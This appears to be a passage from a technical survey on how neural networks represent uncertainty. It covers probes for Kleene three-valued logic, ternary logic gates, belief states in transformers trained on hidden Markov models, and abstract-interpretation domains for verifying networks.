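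### Reading the unknowns inside the network

Li trained probes on each module's output to predict whether any of the four inputs was unknown and what the final answer would be. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

| After this module | Inputs received so far | Any input unknown? | Best possible score | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | a, b | 80.0 | 80.0 | 60.9 |
| Order | a, b, d | 91.1 | 90.8 | 67.2 |
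| Set | a, b, S | 90.8 | 90.8 | 69.7 |
| Logic | all four | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Always guessing "no unknowns" would be right about 52% of the time. The 80.0% accuracy after the arithmetic module is the best any probe could do, so it is not evidence of partial forgetting. If a or b is unknown, the correct prediction is certain. If both are known, the best guess is "no unknowns", which is wrong whenever d or S is unknown. The probability of this error is 0.85² × (1 − 0.85²), or about 20%. After the order and set modules, only one input is still missing, so the limit rises to 90.8%. Li suggests that the order module's result is slightly above this limit possibly because of noise from selecting the best probe.

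For the final answer, Li's reference score is 73.4%, which is what a hypothetical predictor would score if it could tell whether the answer is unknown but could not tell true from false. In Li's sample, 40.3% of the answers are unknown and 55.5% of the rest are true, so a predictor that identified every unknown and guessed "true" for the rest would score 0.403 + 0.597 × 0.555 = 0.734. Every probe tried before the logic module scored lower, and probes with up to six hidden layers scored at most 70.1%.

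The modular design explains most of the contrast between the two columns, although Li regards that contrast as a finding about how the network handles uncertainty, because both kinds of information could travel along the same path. Only the logic module receives the connective and both truth values, so no earlier module could work out the answer. The transformer has no such separation, and a linear probe already scored 75.0% on its input embeddings and 99.9% by the fourth of its eight layers. The late appearance of the answer is therefore specific to Li's modules and doesn't hold for all networks that learn Kleene's logic.

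The individual modules' results are better evidence of three-valued computation. Linear probes recovered whether the comparison was true, false or unknown with almost 100% accuracy after the order module, and did the same for set membership with 98.1% accuracy after the set module. Although training rewarded only the final answer, these are the intermediate values that a step-by-step Kleene evaluation would produce.

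### Patching one intermediate result

Li also used activation patching to test whether the logic module depends on the order module's output. In the example above, Li would run the problem once with d = 6 and once with d unknown, then repeat the first run, replacing the order module's vector with the one from the second.

| | d = 6 | d unknown | d = 6, with the copied vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 ≥ d | true | unknown | unknown |
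| 7 ∈ {2, 5, 11} | false | false | false |
| The two joined by "or" | true | unknown | unknown |

Across the five trained networks, the answer changed from true to unknown in all 4,898 "or" cases. It also changed this way in all 4,719 "and" cases, where the other operand was true.

The experiment's design guarantees these perfect scores, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. According to Li's equations, the logic module receives only the order vector, the set vector and the connective. The set vector and connective are the same in both runs, so the patched run gives the logic module exactly the same inputs as the run with d unknown. Li counted only pairs in which that run had correctly answered "unknown", so the patched run had to give the same answer. Li acknowledges that the experiment is tightly controlled by construction and does not present it as independent proof.

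Copying the order vector from an unrelated problem with different numbers would be more informative. If the answers still followed Kleene's tables, the vector would be working as a truth value that the logic module can use in any context.

THEIA also reports a result that does not concern Kleene's logic. After training on 5-step chains, the network kept a running total modulo 3 with 99.96% accuracy on chains of 500 steps. Li avoided Kleene chains because a single definite value can settle them, as one "false" does in a long series of "and"s. In Li's earlier test on chains of comparisons, the first informative link decided 99.6% of the answers. The modulo-3 network rounds its state to one of three exact codes after every step, which stops small errors from accumulating.

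In the Kleene experiments, "unknown" is both an input symbol and a training label. The experiments show that a network can carry a third value through a calculation when given one, but not that it would develop one on its own.

### Networks with three-valued gates built in

Some researchers build the third value into the network's neurons. In *Polynomial Surrogate Training for Differentiable Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026), each neuron becomes a logic gate with two inputs, and −1, 0 and 1 represent false, unknown and true. A gate needs an output for each of the nine input combinations, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible gates.

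During training, each neuron is a polynomial in its inputs a and b with nine adjustable coefficients, which is enough to represent any of the gates. Kleene's "and", for example, is

(a + b + ab − a² − b² + a²b²) / 2.

After training, Damera and colleagues evaluate each polynomial at the nine combinations and round the results to −1, 0 or 1. This turns the network into a circuit that a person can read gate by gate, but it can reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification test, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 36.1% for a network with 96,000 neurons, and from 52.1% to 48.4% for one with 512,000.

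A three-valued gate need not follow Kleene's logic and could, for instance, output "true" when both inputs are unknown. *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) calls a gate "information-monotone" if filling in an unknown input can never change a definite output. Only 197 of the 19,683 possible gates qualify, including all of Kleene's connectives. If a network contains only such gates, hiding an input can change a definite answer to "unknown" but can never flip it between true and false. This is a form of soundness, and it holds whatever the network learned.

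The trained networks did not fully meet the conditions for the guarantee. Damera and colleagues trained them to predict whether a simulated robot's path through a maze would meet a requirement, such as heading for the goal until it gets there. Using only gates from their target set, which are information-monotone and keep the network's memory stable, reduced accuracy too much. In the final circuits, 76–86% of the gates belonged to this set.

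The choice of labels also mattered. When the labels included only verdicts that the three-valued inputs could support, hiding one input left the verdict unflipped 96.7% of the time, and accuracy was 64.0%. When the labels came from the full data, accuracy rose to 69.8%, but the share of unflipped verdicts fell to 91.7%, about the same as for an ordinary recurrent network (91.3%). Training on labels from the full data rewards a network for giving a definite verdict even when its inputs don't determine one.

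*Logical Neural Networks* (2020) instead uses one neuron for each fact or connective in a set of formulas. Every neuron stores a lower and an upper bound on a truth value between 0 and 1. A low lower bound with a high upper bound means "unknown", and a lower bound above the upper one means the formulas contradict each other. Neurons usually start as unknown, and inference can only tighten their bounds. *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics* (2020) proves that sound and complete inference is possible for these networks. However, Li points out that someone has to write the formulas first.

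*Clause-Factored Bilateral State Grounding and Scoped Passivity for Counterfactual Open-World Deductive Reasoning* (2026) describes a network that reads its facts from ordinary sentences. The network stores evidence for and against each fact in separate channels, and treats a fact as unknown when both channels are near zero. A single scale from false to true could not distinguish a lack of evidence from equally strong evidence on both sides.

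### Three meanings of "unknown"

The designers of all these networks decided what the third value means, but researchers have to work out what a third signal stands for in a language model trained on ordinary text. It could stand for at least three things.

*A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (2026) defines a statement as undetermined if it is true in some situations that fit the premises and false in others. If we know only that everyone in a choir reads music and that Ana reads music, then "Ana is in the choir" is undetermined. Whether a statement counts as unknown also depends on the rule for missing information. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), a benchmark for language models, varies this rule while keeping the facts and the question the same. A statement that can be neither derived nor refuted is unknown under an "open-world"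 rule but false under a "closed-world" rule.

The model may be unable to determine whether Ana is a member. Her membership might follow from the premises by a long argument that the model fails to find, or it might be a fact that was missing from the training data.

A statement may also be neither true nor false because it is meaningless or is about something that doesn't exist. *A Logical 3-valued Semantics for Nondeterministic Choice* (2026) contrasts Kleene's third value, for an outcome that is not yet determined, with the logician Dmitri Bochvar's, for a meaningless statement. Under Bochvar's, a compound statement is meaningless if any part of it is, as in weak Kleene logic.

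Kleene's tables do not exactly match even the first meaning. If it is unknown whether Ana is in the choir, the tables make "Ana is in the choir or she is not" unknown too, although that statement follows from any premises.

### Three-way probes on pretrained models

Many probing studies cannot detect a third value because they use only true and false statements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), for example, tested 14 models on pairs of true and false statements. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) added a "neither" class and tested 16 openly available models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The "neither" statements use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

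Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three linear probes, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the rest, and combined their scores. Their method also learns which words carry the signal, since "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until the next word. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified statements about invented entities as one or the other, even when allowed to abstain. The combined probe did better and transferred better between subjects.

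The directions that the probes found for "true" and "false" had an effective rank of 1.93, close to the 2 of perpendicular directions. The rank would be 1 if "true" and "false" were opposite ends of a single line. A statement can therefore score low on "true" without scoring high on "false", which makes a third category possible.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then shifted the hidden state along the "true" direction just before the model produced the final word of a statement. This affected the probability of the correct word more than that of a random word, with a standardised effect of 0.439, compared with 0.155 for a simpler true–false probe. They tested only directions for truth, so the result does not show that the models use the "neither" signal.

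The meaning of the "neither" signal is also unclear. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define a statement as "neither" when the model's knowledge does not sufficiently support either the statement or its negation, which is the "not known to the model" meaning. But their examples are about things that do not exist, so the probe might just detect unfamiliar names. They acknowledge that these statements need further validation as stand-ins for unknown facts.

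*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 21 models and added statements about well-known fictional things, such as Bikini Bottom, the cartoon city. When given a list of fictional or invented statements in the prompt and then asked about true ones, the models often stopped endorsing more than half of the true statements they had previously accepted. Invented statements generally had a larger effect than fictional ones, and simple differences in wording could not fully explain the gap. Familiarity therefore matters even among statements that share the label "neither".

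Conjunction is another obstacle to reading this third value as Kleene's. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define "true" as support above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for both "true" and "false", and two independent statements each have a probability of 0.92. Both count as true, but the probability that both hold is about 0.85, so their conjunction counts as "neither", whereas in Kleene's logic the conjunction of two true statements is always true.

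Models' written answers also mix the meanings of "unknown". In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two older models, 204 logic problems without letting them write out their reasoning. GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" to 41.5% of the problems that had a definite answer, and Claude to 72.6%. A probe trained to predict these answers would group problems that the premises leave open with problems that the model failed to solve. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that how a question is posed can also lead a model to abstain.

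Huang and colleagues reduced the unnecessary unknowns by asking the model about each statement and its negation. The two answers should follow Kleene's table for "not". If they didn't, or if both were "unknown", the researchers asked follow-up questions. Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 42.2% to 49.0% for Claude.

A similar test on hidden states could use "or". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad deliberately used only simple statements, so their results don't show how a model evaluates a compound statement when one part is "neither". A researcher could give a model premises that don't settle whether p is true, check that a probe classifies p as undetermined, and then probe "p or not p" to see whether the model gives the same needless "unknown" as Kleene's tables.

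## Do networks track uncertainty as probabilities over hidden states?

Kleene's "unknown" covers both a statement that is almost certainly true and one that is as likely to be false as true, whereas a belief state would assign them different probabilities. To find out whether networks compute belief states, researchers train them on random processes simple enough that the correct probabilities are known exactly.

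### The Bayesian update

Most of these experiments use a hidden Markov model (HMM), a random process with a fixed set of states that an observer cannot see. At each step, the process changes state or stays in the same one and emits a visible symbol, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An HMM is a special case of a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine whose transitions carry numbers.

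Suppose an HMM has three states and the observer's belief is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The observer then sees a symbol that the first state emits with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Multiplying each state's probability by its likelihood gives (0.45, 0.05, 0), and dividing by the total of 0.5 gives a new belief of (0.9, 0.1, 0). The first two states are still the only possible ones, so a description that recorded only the set of possible states would not change, even though the first state is now nine times as likely as the second.

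The full update also allows for movement between states. Let T(x) be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and emits the symbol x. If the belief η is a row of probabilities, the new belief is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing x at all, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

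### Belief states in small transformers

This line of research began with Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next symbol emitted by an HMM, without showing them its states. They then looked for belief states in the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer takes as input and adds to.

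One of their processes, Mess3, has three states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other symbols with probability 0.075. If all three states are equally likely at first, seeing A gives the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B comes next, the belief is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). B is evidence for the second state, but the process rarely moves, so the first state is still fairly likely.

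A point in a triangle can represent three probabilities that add up to 1, with the corners representing certainty. Each symbol maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it. A long sequence applies these maps repeatedly, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief for every input sequence and fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the residual stream to the three probabilities. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A linear map from 64 activations might have produced a fractal by chance, so they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences and refitted the map. All the points then collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. The fractal became sharper as training went on.

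In Mess3, sequences that lead to similar beliefs also lead to similar predictions for the next symbol, so the map might recover only the predictions that the network was trained to make. A second process, RRXOR, emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and repeats. The observer has to work out where in this cycle the process is. Many of the 36 possible belief states give the same prediction for the next bit, so RRXOR can separate beliefs from predictions. The distances between decoded beliefs closely matched the distances between correct beliefs (R² of 0.95), but not the distances between next-bit predictions (R² of 0.31).

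For RRXOR, the linear map worked only when it used the activations of all layers together. Shai and colleagues suggest that the last layer can drop distinctions that do not affect the next bit. They did not test whether the network uses the decoded beliefs to make its predictions.

### Untrained networks and patching

A good linear fit does not by itself show that a network learned to compute beliefs. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained two-layer transformers on four-state HMMs and varied how clearly the symbols revealed the state. Probes recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.93 in the clearest case, 0.85 in the middle one and 0.78 in the least clear. But probes on an untrained transformer did about as well, as did probes given only the last four symbols. In these processes, recent symbols largely determine the belief, and a probe can recover those symbols even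 from a network with random weights.

The fractal that Shai and colleagues found improved during training, so X's result does not overturn theirs. But it means a belief probe needs an untrained network as a baseline, for the same reason Jin and Rinard had to ask how much of the robot's state their probes were computing.

X also used activation patching. It sorted the activations into four clusters, one for each hidden state, then replaced the activation at one position with one from another sequence. It measured the change in the model's prediction by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the clearest case, the change averaged 0.009 when the replacement came from the same cluster and 0.236 when it came from a different one. In the least clear case, both changes were tiny (0.001 and 0.003).

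This is weaker evidence that the network uses the belief than it seems. The patched site's label suggests that it is the output of the last layer. If so, the swap replaces one prediction with another, and the test shows only that sequences in the same cluster lead to similar predictions, not that any later computation depends on the belief.

### Beliefs without a running update

Bayesian updating is sequential because each belief is computed from the previous one, but a transformer processes all input positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer overcomes this mismatch on Mess3 processes.

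The layer has two parts. The first, attention, combines information from different positions. It starts from π, the long-run probabilities of the hidden states, and adds a separate correction for each symbol so far:

estimate = π + Σₛ [P(state now | symbol at position s) − π].

Older symbols carry less information about the current state, so their influence decays exponentially, by 45% with each step back in one of the processes. The sum treats each symbol separately, so it does not give the correct belief, and its points form a different fractal from the true one. The second part of the layer, a small ordinary network, then reshapes this fractal into approximately the right one.

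The decoded belief therefore changes with each new symbol roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but the network never computes it from the previous belief. In a one-layer transformer, the finished belief at one position is not an input to any later position. Overwriting it would leave all later beliefs unchanged, so the network would fail the patching test for a running abstract state.

Deeper transformers can match the correct uncertainty very closely. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, generated a new five-state HMM for every sequence and described it at the start, so a model could not succeed by memorising one process. They compared the entropy of the model's output, a measure of uncertainty in bits, with the exact value. A nine-layer transformer trained on 20-step sequences had an average error of 0.000075 bits at 20 steps, 0.0125 bits at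 30 and 0.029 bits at 50. These errors are small but grow with length, so the accuracy at the training length does not extend to arbitrarily long inputs.

### Separate beliefs about separate variables

Real text depends on many hidden variables, and the number of joint states grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables with three values each have 59,049 joint states. If the variables are independent, a network could avoid storing a probability for each joint state. For instance, if one variable has probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another has (0.3, 0.7), the four joint probabilities are the products 0.27, 0.63, 0.03 and 0.07. The network can store just the two lists, because they determine the joint probabilities.

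In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers do this. They ran five hidden processes in parallel, three of them versions of Mess3, and gave each combination of outputs its own token. The transformer saw only these 432 tokens, with nothing to indicate that each stood for five outputs. A joint belief would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in two each, or ten in total.

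After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The result was similar in a wider model with room for all 242 dimensions, so limited space does not explain the low number. The beliefs also occupied nearly orthogonal subspaces, so changing one belief barely affects the readings for the others.

Keeping a separate belief about each process loses no information, even if the processes influence one another, as long as each token updates each belief separately. Shai and colleagues broke this condition by sometimes replacing the token with a random one. The observer can't tell which tokens are random, and this uncertainty affects all five beliefs together, making them correlated. The transformers still began by compressing their activations to about ten dimensions. At higher noise levels, the activations later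 expanded to represent some of the correlations. At low levels, they stayed compact, which made the predictions slightly worse.

Storing a separate belief for each variable makes the same compromise as a sign analysis that stores one sign per variable. Suppose p and q are always equal and each is true half the time. Separate beliefs give "p is true and q is false" a probability of ¼, although this combination never occurs. But if the separate beliefs are exact, they give every combination that can occur a positive probability. They are therefore a sound but imprecise description of what is possible, and a network that stores uncertainty this way should make the same kind of errors as Kleene's tables do on "p or not p".

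### Number sequences and natural-looking text

Models trained on ordinary text also seem to represent some properties of a random process. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave the pretrained model Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's prediction for the next one approximated the whole distribution. Its hidden states lay along smooth curves as the mean or the spread varied. Probes distinguished nine possible means with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last.

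When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the mean of the model's predictions soon followed, but their spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to its correct value. Sarfati and colleagues also changed the hidden states directly to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500. Moving the states in a straight line towards those for 700 made the predictions too spread out, while moving them along the curve kept the spread close to its original value.

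These experiments show that the curve is connected to the model's output, but "belief" describes what it encodes only loosely. Predicting that the next number will be 500, give or take 100, is different from being uncertain about the mean. After 1,000 numbers, an ideal observer would know the mean almost exactly but still expect the next number to vary by 100. The wider spread after the jump may reflect real uncertainty about the process, but the curves for mean and spread do not separate that uncertainty from the expected variation in the numbers.

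*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to the HMM experiments by adding a known hidden variable to prose. Jerpelea had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while adding one of eight chosen vectors to its activations at every token, which slightly changed its choice of words. The vectors formed a ring, and at each token the process kept the same vector with probability 0.95 or otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea had the model's word probabilities under each vector, and so could calculate an ideal reader's exact belief about which vector was in use.

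A new transformer with 110 million parameters then learned to predict this text, without access to the writing model or the ring. The table gives results for linear probes on this network and on a control network. The control's training text was made with the same eight vectors, but each switch was equally likely to go to any of the other seven.

| | R² for the ideal reader's belief | Accuracy for the true state |
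|---|---|---|
| Ideal reader | 1 | 0.762 |
| Network trained on ring text | 0.49 | 0.577 |
| Network trained on text with no ring | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Random guessing would identify the state 12.5% of the time, so the network picked up the planted variable. But the control did nearly as well when tested on the same ring text, so most of the score comes from recognising how each vector affects the wording. Only the 0.08 difference in R² can be credited to knowing how the variable moves. The two networks did equally well on the part of each document before the first switch, where knowing the ring could not help, which supports this reading.

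Jerpelea also averaged the network's activations for each of the eight states, and the averages formed a ring in the right order. This could have been an artefact, because traces of the previous state would pull each average towards its neighbours. To rule this out, Jerpelea used only text from before the first switch, which has no previous state. The ring was no longer visible in the main directions of variation, but a search for a circular pattern still found one that explained 38% of the variance, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Jerpelea did no patching, so it is not known whether the network uses this ring to predict words.

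### Code that reveals its state only in part

A program's output often narrows down its state without fully determining it. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* examines this problem for linear recurrent networks, whose memory after each token is a linear function of the memory before it. This linearity makes them fast to train.

Networks can track state very well when every step is visible. In one experiment, networks read Python sessions that shuffled five variables and occasionally printed part of the result. A version of DeltaNet with 280 million parameters learned to track the order and stayed accurate on sessions longer than those in its training data. A transformer of the same size did not learn the task.

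Now suppose the code contains `if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a`. The two orders are equally likely afterwards, so the belief is (0.5, 0.5). If the program then prints `a`'s original value, the swapped order is impossible. That leaves (0.5, 0), and dividing by the total gives (1, 0). Here a linear network can avoid the division by overwriting its memory, because the printed value determines the whole state.

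If several states remain possible, the correct new belief depends on the old one, so the network cannot just overwrite it. Dividing the belief by its total is not a linear operation, so the network has to leave the total below 1 and correct it only when it produces an output. For example, if the belief over three states is (0, ½, ½), a random step might move half the probability to the first state, and a printed value might then rule that state out. The correct belief is (0, ½, ½) again, but the linear memory holds (0, ¼, ¼), then (0, ⅛, ⅛) after another round. After about 150 rounds, these values would round to zero as standard 32-bit numbers, and the belief would be lost.

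This representation is also large, since five variables have 120 possible orders. A 5 × 5 table of the probability that each position holds each value would be smaller. When the program prints a value, the network can write a new 1 into the table, which prevents some of the decay. But a program with three variables could repeatedly swap the last two at random and then print that the second is back in place. The third must then be back in place too, yet its entry halves every time and eventually becomes zero, so the table would exclude the true state.

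The argument covers only these two representations, and the experiments did not include random steps. Mamba, another architecture with a linear memory update, did well in Agarwal and colleagues' HMM test, with an average error of 0.024 bits, compared with 0.049 for a transformer of similar size. Those models trained on only 20 steps, which may be too few for the decay to matter.

### From probabilities to sets of possible states

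The support of a belief is the set of states to which it gives positive probability. For an exact belief, the support after an update depends only on the previous support and the new symbol. The support is therefore a set-valued abstract state with an exact abstract transformer, and a network that tracked beliefs perfectly would also track the set of possible states.

Most HMM experiments hardly test this, because the observations never rule out a hidden state. In Mess3, every state can follow every other and emit every symbol, so the support of the belief always contains all three states. A set-based analysis would therefore give the same result for any data, even though the belief changes with every symbol.

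Agarwal and colleagues did include a task in which possibilities disappear. The model is given examples from a secret one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, then has to predict the output for a new input. Every output already used is impossible, and the rest are equally likely. The entropy of a transformer's predictions was within 0.003 bits of the correct value on average. However, the last step in such a model, the softmax function, gives even impossible outputs a positive probability. A researcher who wants a set of possible outputs therefore has to choose a threshold below which a probability counts as zero.

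A threshold can make the set unsound. If the belief is again (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the process stays in one state while three symbols each favour the first state by 9 to 1, the second state's probability falls to 1/730, or about 0.14%. A threshold of 1% would drop the second state, although it would be the true one in 1 of every 730 such cases on average. If a network rounded the probability to zero in its own calculation, Bayes' rule could never restore it, since zero times any likelihood is zero.

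A bound on the error for every input would help. If a decoded probability were never off by more than δ, a threshold of t would drop only states whose true probability was below t + δ. This would limit the risk of missing the true state but would not guarantee soundness.

### Probabilistic abstract interpretation

Probabilistic abstract interpretation connects the two approaches formally by replacing sets of states with probability distributions. As *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* explains, a linear map A takes a detailed distribution to a coarser one. For example, it can add up the probabilities of all the negative numbers. A second map, G, goes back the other way. It is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of A, a standard substitute for an inverse when information has been lost. In this example, it divides the probability of "negative" equally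 among the negative numbers. If f is the real operation on distributions and A′ is the abstraction for its outputs, the abstract transformer is

f# = A′ f G.

Suppose x and y are whole numbers from −3 to 3, all equally likely. Each is negative with probability 3/7, zero with probability 1/7 and positive with probability 3/7. A small network layer adds x and y and replaces any negative result with zero. The abstract calculation gives the exact output probabilities, 4/7 for zero and 3/7 for a positive number.

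The result is right because the numbers really are spread evenly. If x were always −3 and y always 1, the layer would always return zero. But the abstract description would still contain only "x is negative and y is positive", and G treats all nine such pairs as equally likely. Three of them have a positive sum, so the calculation would give a positive output a probability of ⅓. In other cases, the same assumption could understate the probability of a dangerous output. Because the framework describes average behaviour, *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* calls it "not safe", in contrast to classical abstract interpretation.

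The method handles continuous inputs by dividing the input space into a grid and using one point to represent each cell. This reduces the work but can miss behaviour elsewhere in the cell, so even the set of possible outputs may be incomplete.

The demonstrations are very small. Most are worked examples with two inputs, and the largest is a classifier of handwritten digits with 887,530 parameters. Its input images have 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, which gives far too many combinations to check. The analysis therefore reduces each image to 16 square blocks that are either fully dark or fully bright, leaving 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns. It shows, for instance, that a bright top-left corner makes the network more likely to answer "3", but it does not prove any property of the network on real images.

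## How does abstract interpretation bound what a network can do?

Classical abstract interpretation, unlike the probabilistic kind, gives bounds that are guaranteed to contain every output a network can produce from a region of inputs, such as all images that differ only slightly from one photograph. The analysis starts with that region and applies a sound abstract transformer for each layer.

### The verification question

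A verification question consists of a network h, a condition φ on its input and a condition ψ on its output. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, define the goal as showing that

φ(x) implies ψ(h(x)), for every input x.

The most common example is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. For a picture of a 7, φ might allow each pixel to change by up to ε, while ψ requires the score for "7" to stay above the score for every other digit. The margin is the score for "7" minus the highest other score, so the property holds if the margin is positive for every image φ allows. Testing all of these images is impossible, because a standard picture of a digit has 784 pixels, and even two possible values per pixel would give 2⁷⁸⁴ images.

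A verifier can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample (an input that satisfies φ but whose output violates ψ) or return "unknown". An annual competition for verifiers awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for "unknown" or a timeout, and it deducts 150 points for a wrong answer (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

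Abstract interpretation on its own can only prove a property or return "unknown". If part of the final description violates ψ, this may be a false alarm, so to refute the property the verifier has to find an actual input and confirm the violation by running the network on it.

Most networks are simpler to analyse than ordinary programs in one respect, because they apply the same layers in the same order every time, so there are no loops to widen or paths to join. Müller and colleagues study an exception, a type of network that repeats one operation until its result stops changing. A standard loop analysis would join the states from all the repetitions, including early values that the network never outputs. Müller and colleagues prove that these joins are unnecessary. The analyst can apply the abstract transformer until the new description fits inside the previous one, and that description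 covers every final value. In their two-input example, the standard analysis cannot establish the class because its output range includes zero, while their method proves the class by giving a range that is entirely positive.

### Intervals

Most layers first apply an affine operation, which multiplies the inputs by fixed weights, sums the products and adds a constant. They then apply an activation function to each result separately. A common one is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

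A very small network is enough to compare the main abstract domains. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For any x, one term is zero and the other is the absolute value of x, so the possible outputs are exactly the numbers from 0 to 1.

The interval domain stores a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every quantity. To compute the lower bound of an affine operation's output, the analyser uses each input's lower bound if its weight is positive and its upper bound if its weight is negative. It does the reverse for the upper bound. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the analyser applies it to both ends, turning [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

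In the example, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], so both ReLU terms lie in [0, 1] and their sum lies in [0, 2]. This bound is sound, but an output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The bounds on the two terms are exact, and all the imprecision comes from adding them as if they were unrelated.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps some of these relations by writing each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each ranging from −1 to 1. In the example, x = ε₁ and −x = −ε₁, so their sum is exactly zero and the zonotope avoids the error that intervals make on x − x. Affine operations never lose precision in this domain, because the analyser can apply them directly to the centre and the coefficients.

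ReLU is harder because its graph has a bend at zero. If l ≥ 0, the output equals the input, and if u ≤ 0, the output is zero. If the range includes both signs, Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, encloses the graph between two parallel lines with slope λ:

λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ λx + u(1 − λ).

The slope λ = u/(u − l) is the steepest for which the upper line still covers the graph, and it also minimizes the enclosed area. The output zonotope is then λ times the input, plus η, plus η times a new variable that accounts for the gap between the lines. Here η = u(1 − λ)/2.

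With l = −1 and u = 1, the slope is ½ and η is ¼. The two terms become

ReLU(x): ¼ + ½ε₁ + ¼ε₂

ReLU(−x): ¼ − ½ε₁ + ¼ε₃

Their sum is ½ + ¼ε₂ + ¼ε₃, which ranges from 0 to 1. This range is exact because the terms that depend on x cancel.

For ReLU(x) alone, however, the zonotope gives [−½, 1], which includes negative values that ReLU can never produce, while the interval [0, 1] is exact. Neither domain is always more precise. The reason is the choice of slope, since any slope from 0 to ½ is sound here:

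| Slope λ | Bounds on ReLU(x) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |
| ¼ | [−¼, 1] | [0, 1½] |
| ½ | [−½, 1] | [0, 1] |
| True range | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

A slope of 0 reproduces the interval result. A steeper slope preserves more of the connection with x, which helps only if a later operation uses it.

Even with the steepest slope, the zonotope does not describe the network exactly. Its expression for y no longer contains ε₁, so it allows y = 1 when x = 0. If another layer computed y − x, the zonotope would give a range of [−1, 2], but the true range is [0, 2].

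An analyser can remove the impossible negative values by adding the constraints that a ReLU's output is at least zero and at least as large as its input. It then has to solve a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, to find each bound. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses both plain and constrained zonotopes to bound how far a network's output can move when its numbers are rounded to a few bits. For the two smallest input regions tested, constrained zonotopes gave bounds 70–85% narrower on average than an existing method based on linear bounds, but the existing method was tighter for larger regions. Plain zonotopes were nearly 300 times faster on average than the existing method.

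### Linear bounds

Another way to preserve relations is to bound each neuron above and below by linear expressions. Two well-known methods that do this are DeepPoly, from *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), and CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018).

For an affine operation, the upper and lower expressions are the same, namely the operation itself. For a ReLU whose input can have either sign, the bounds are

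ax ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1.

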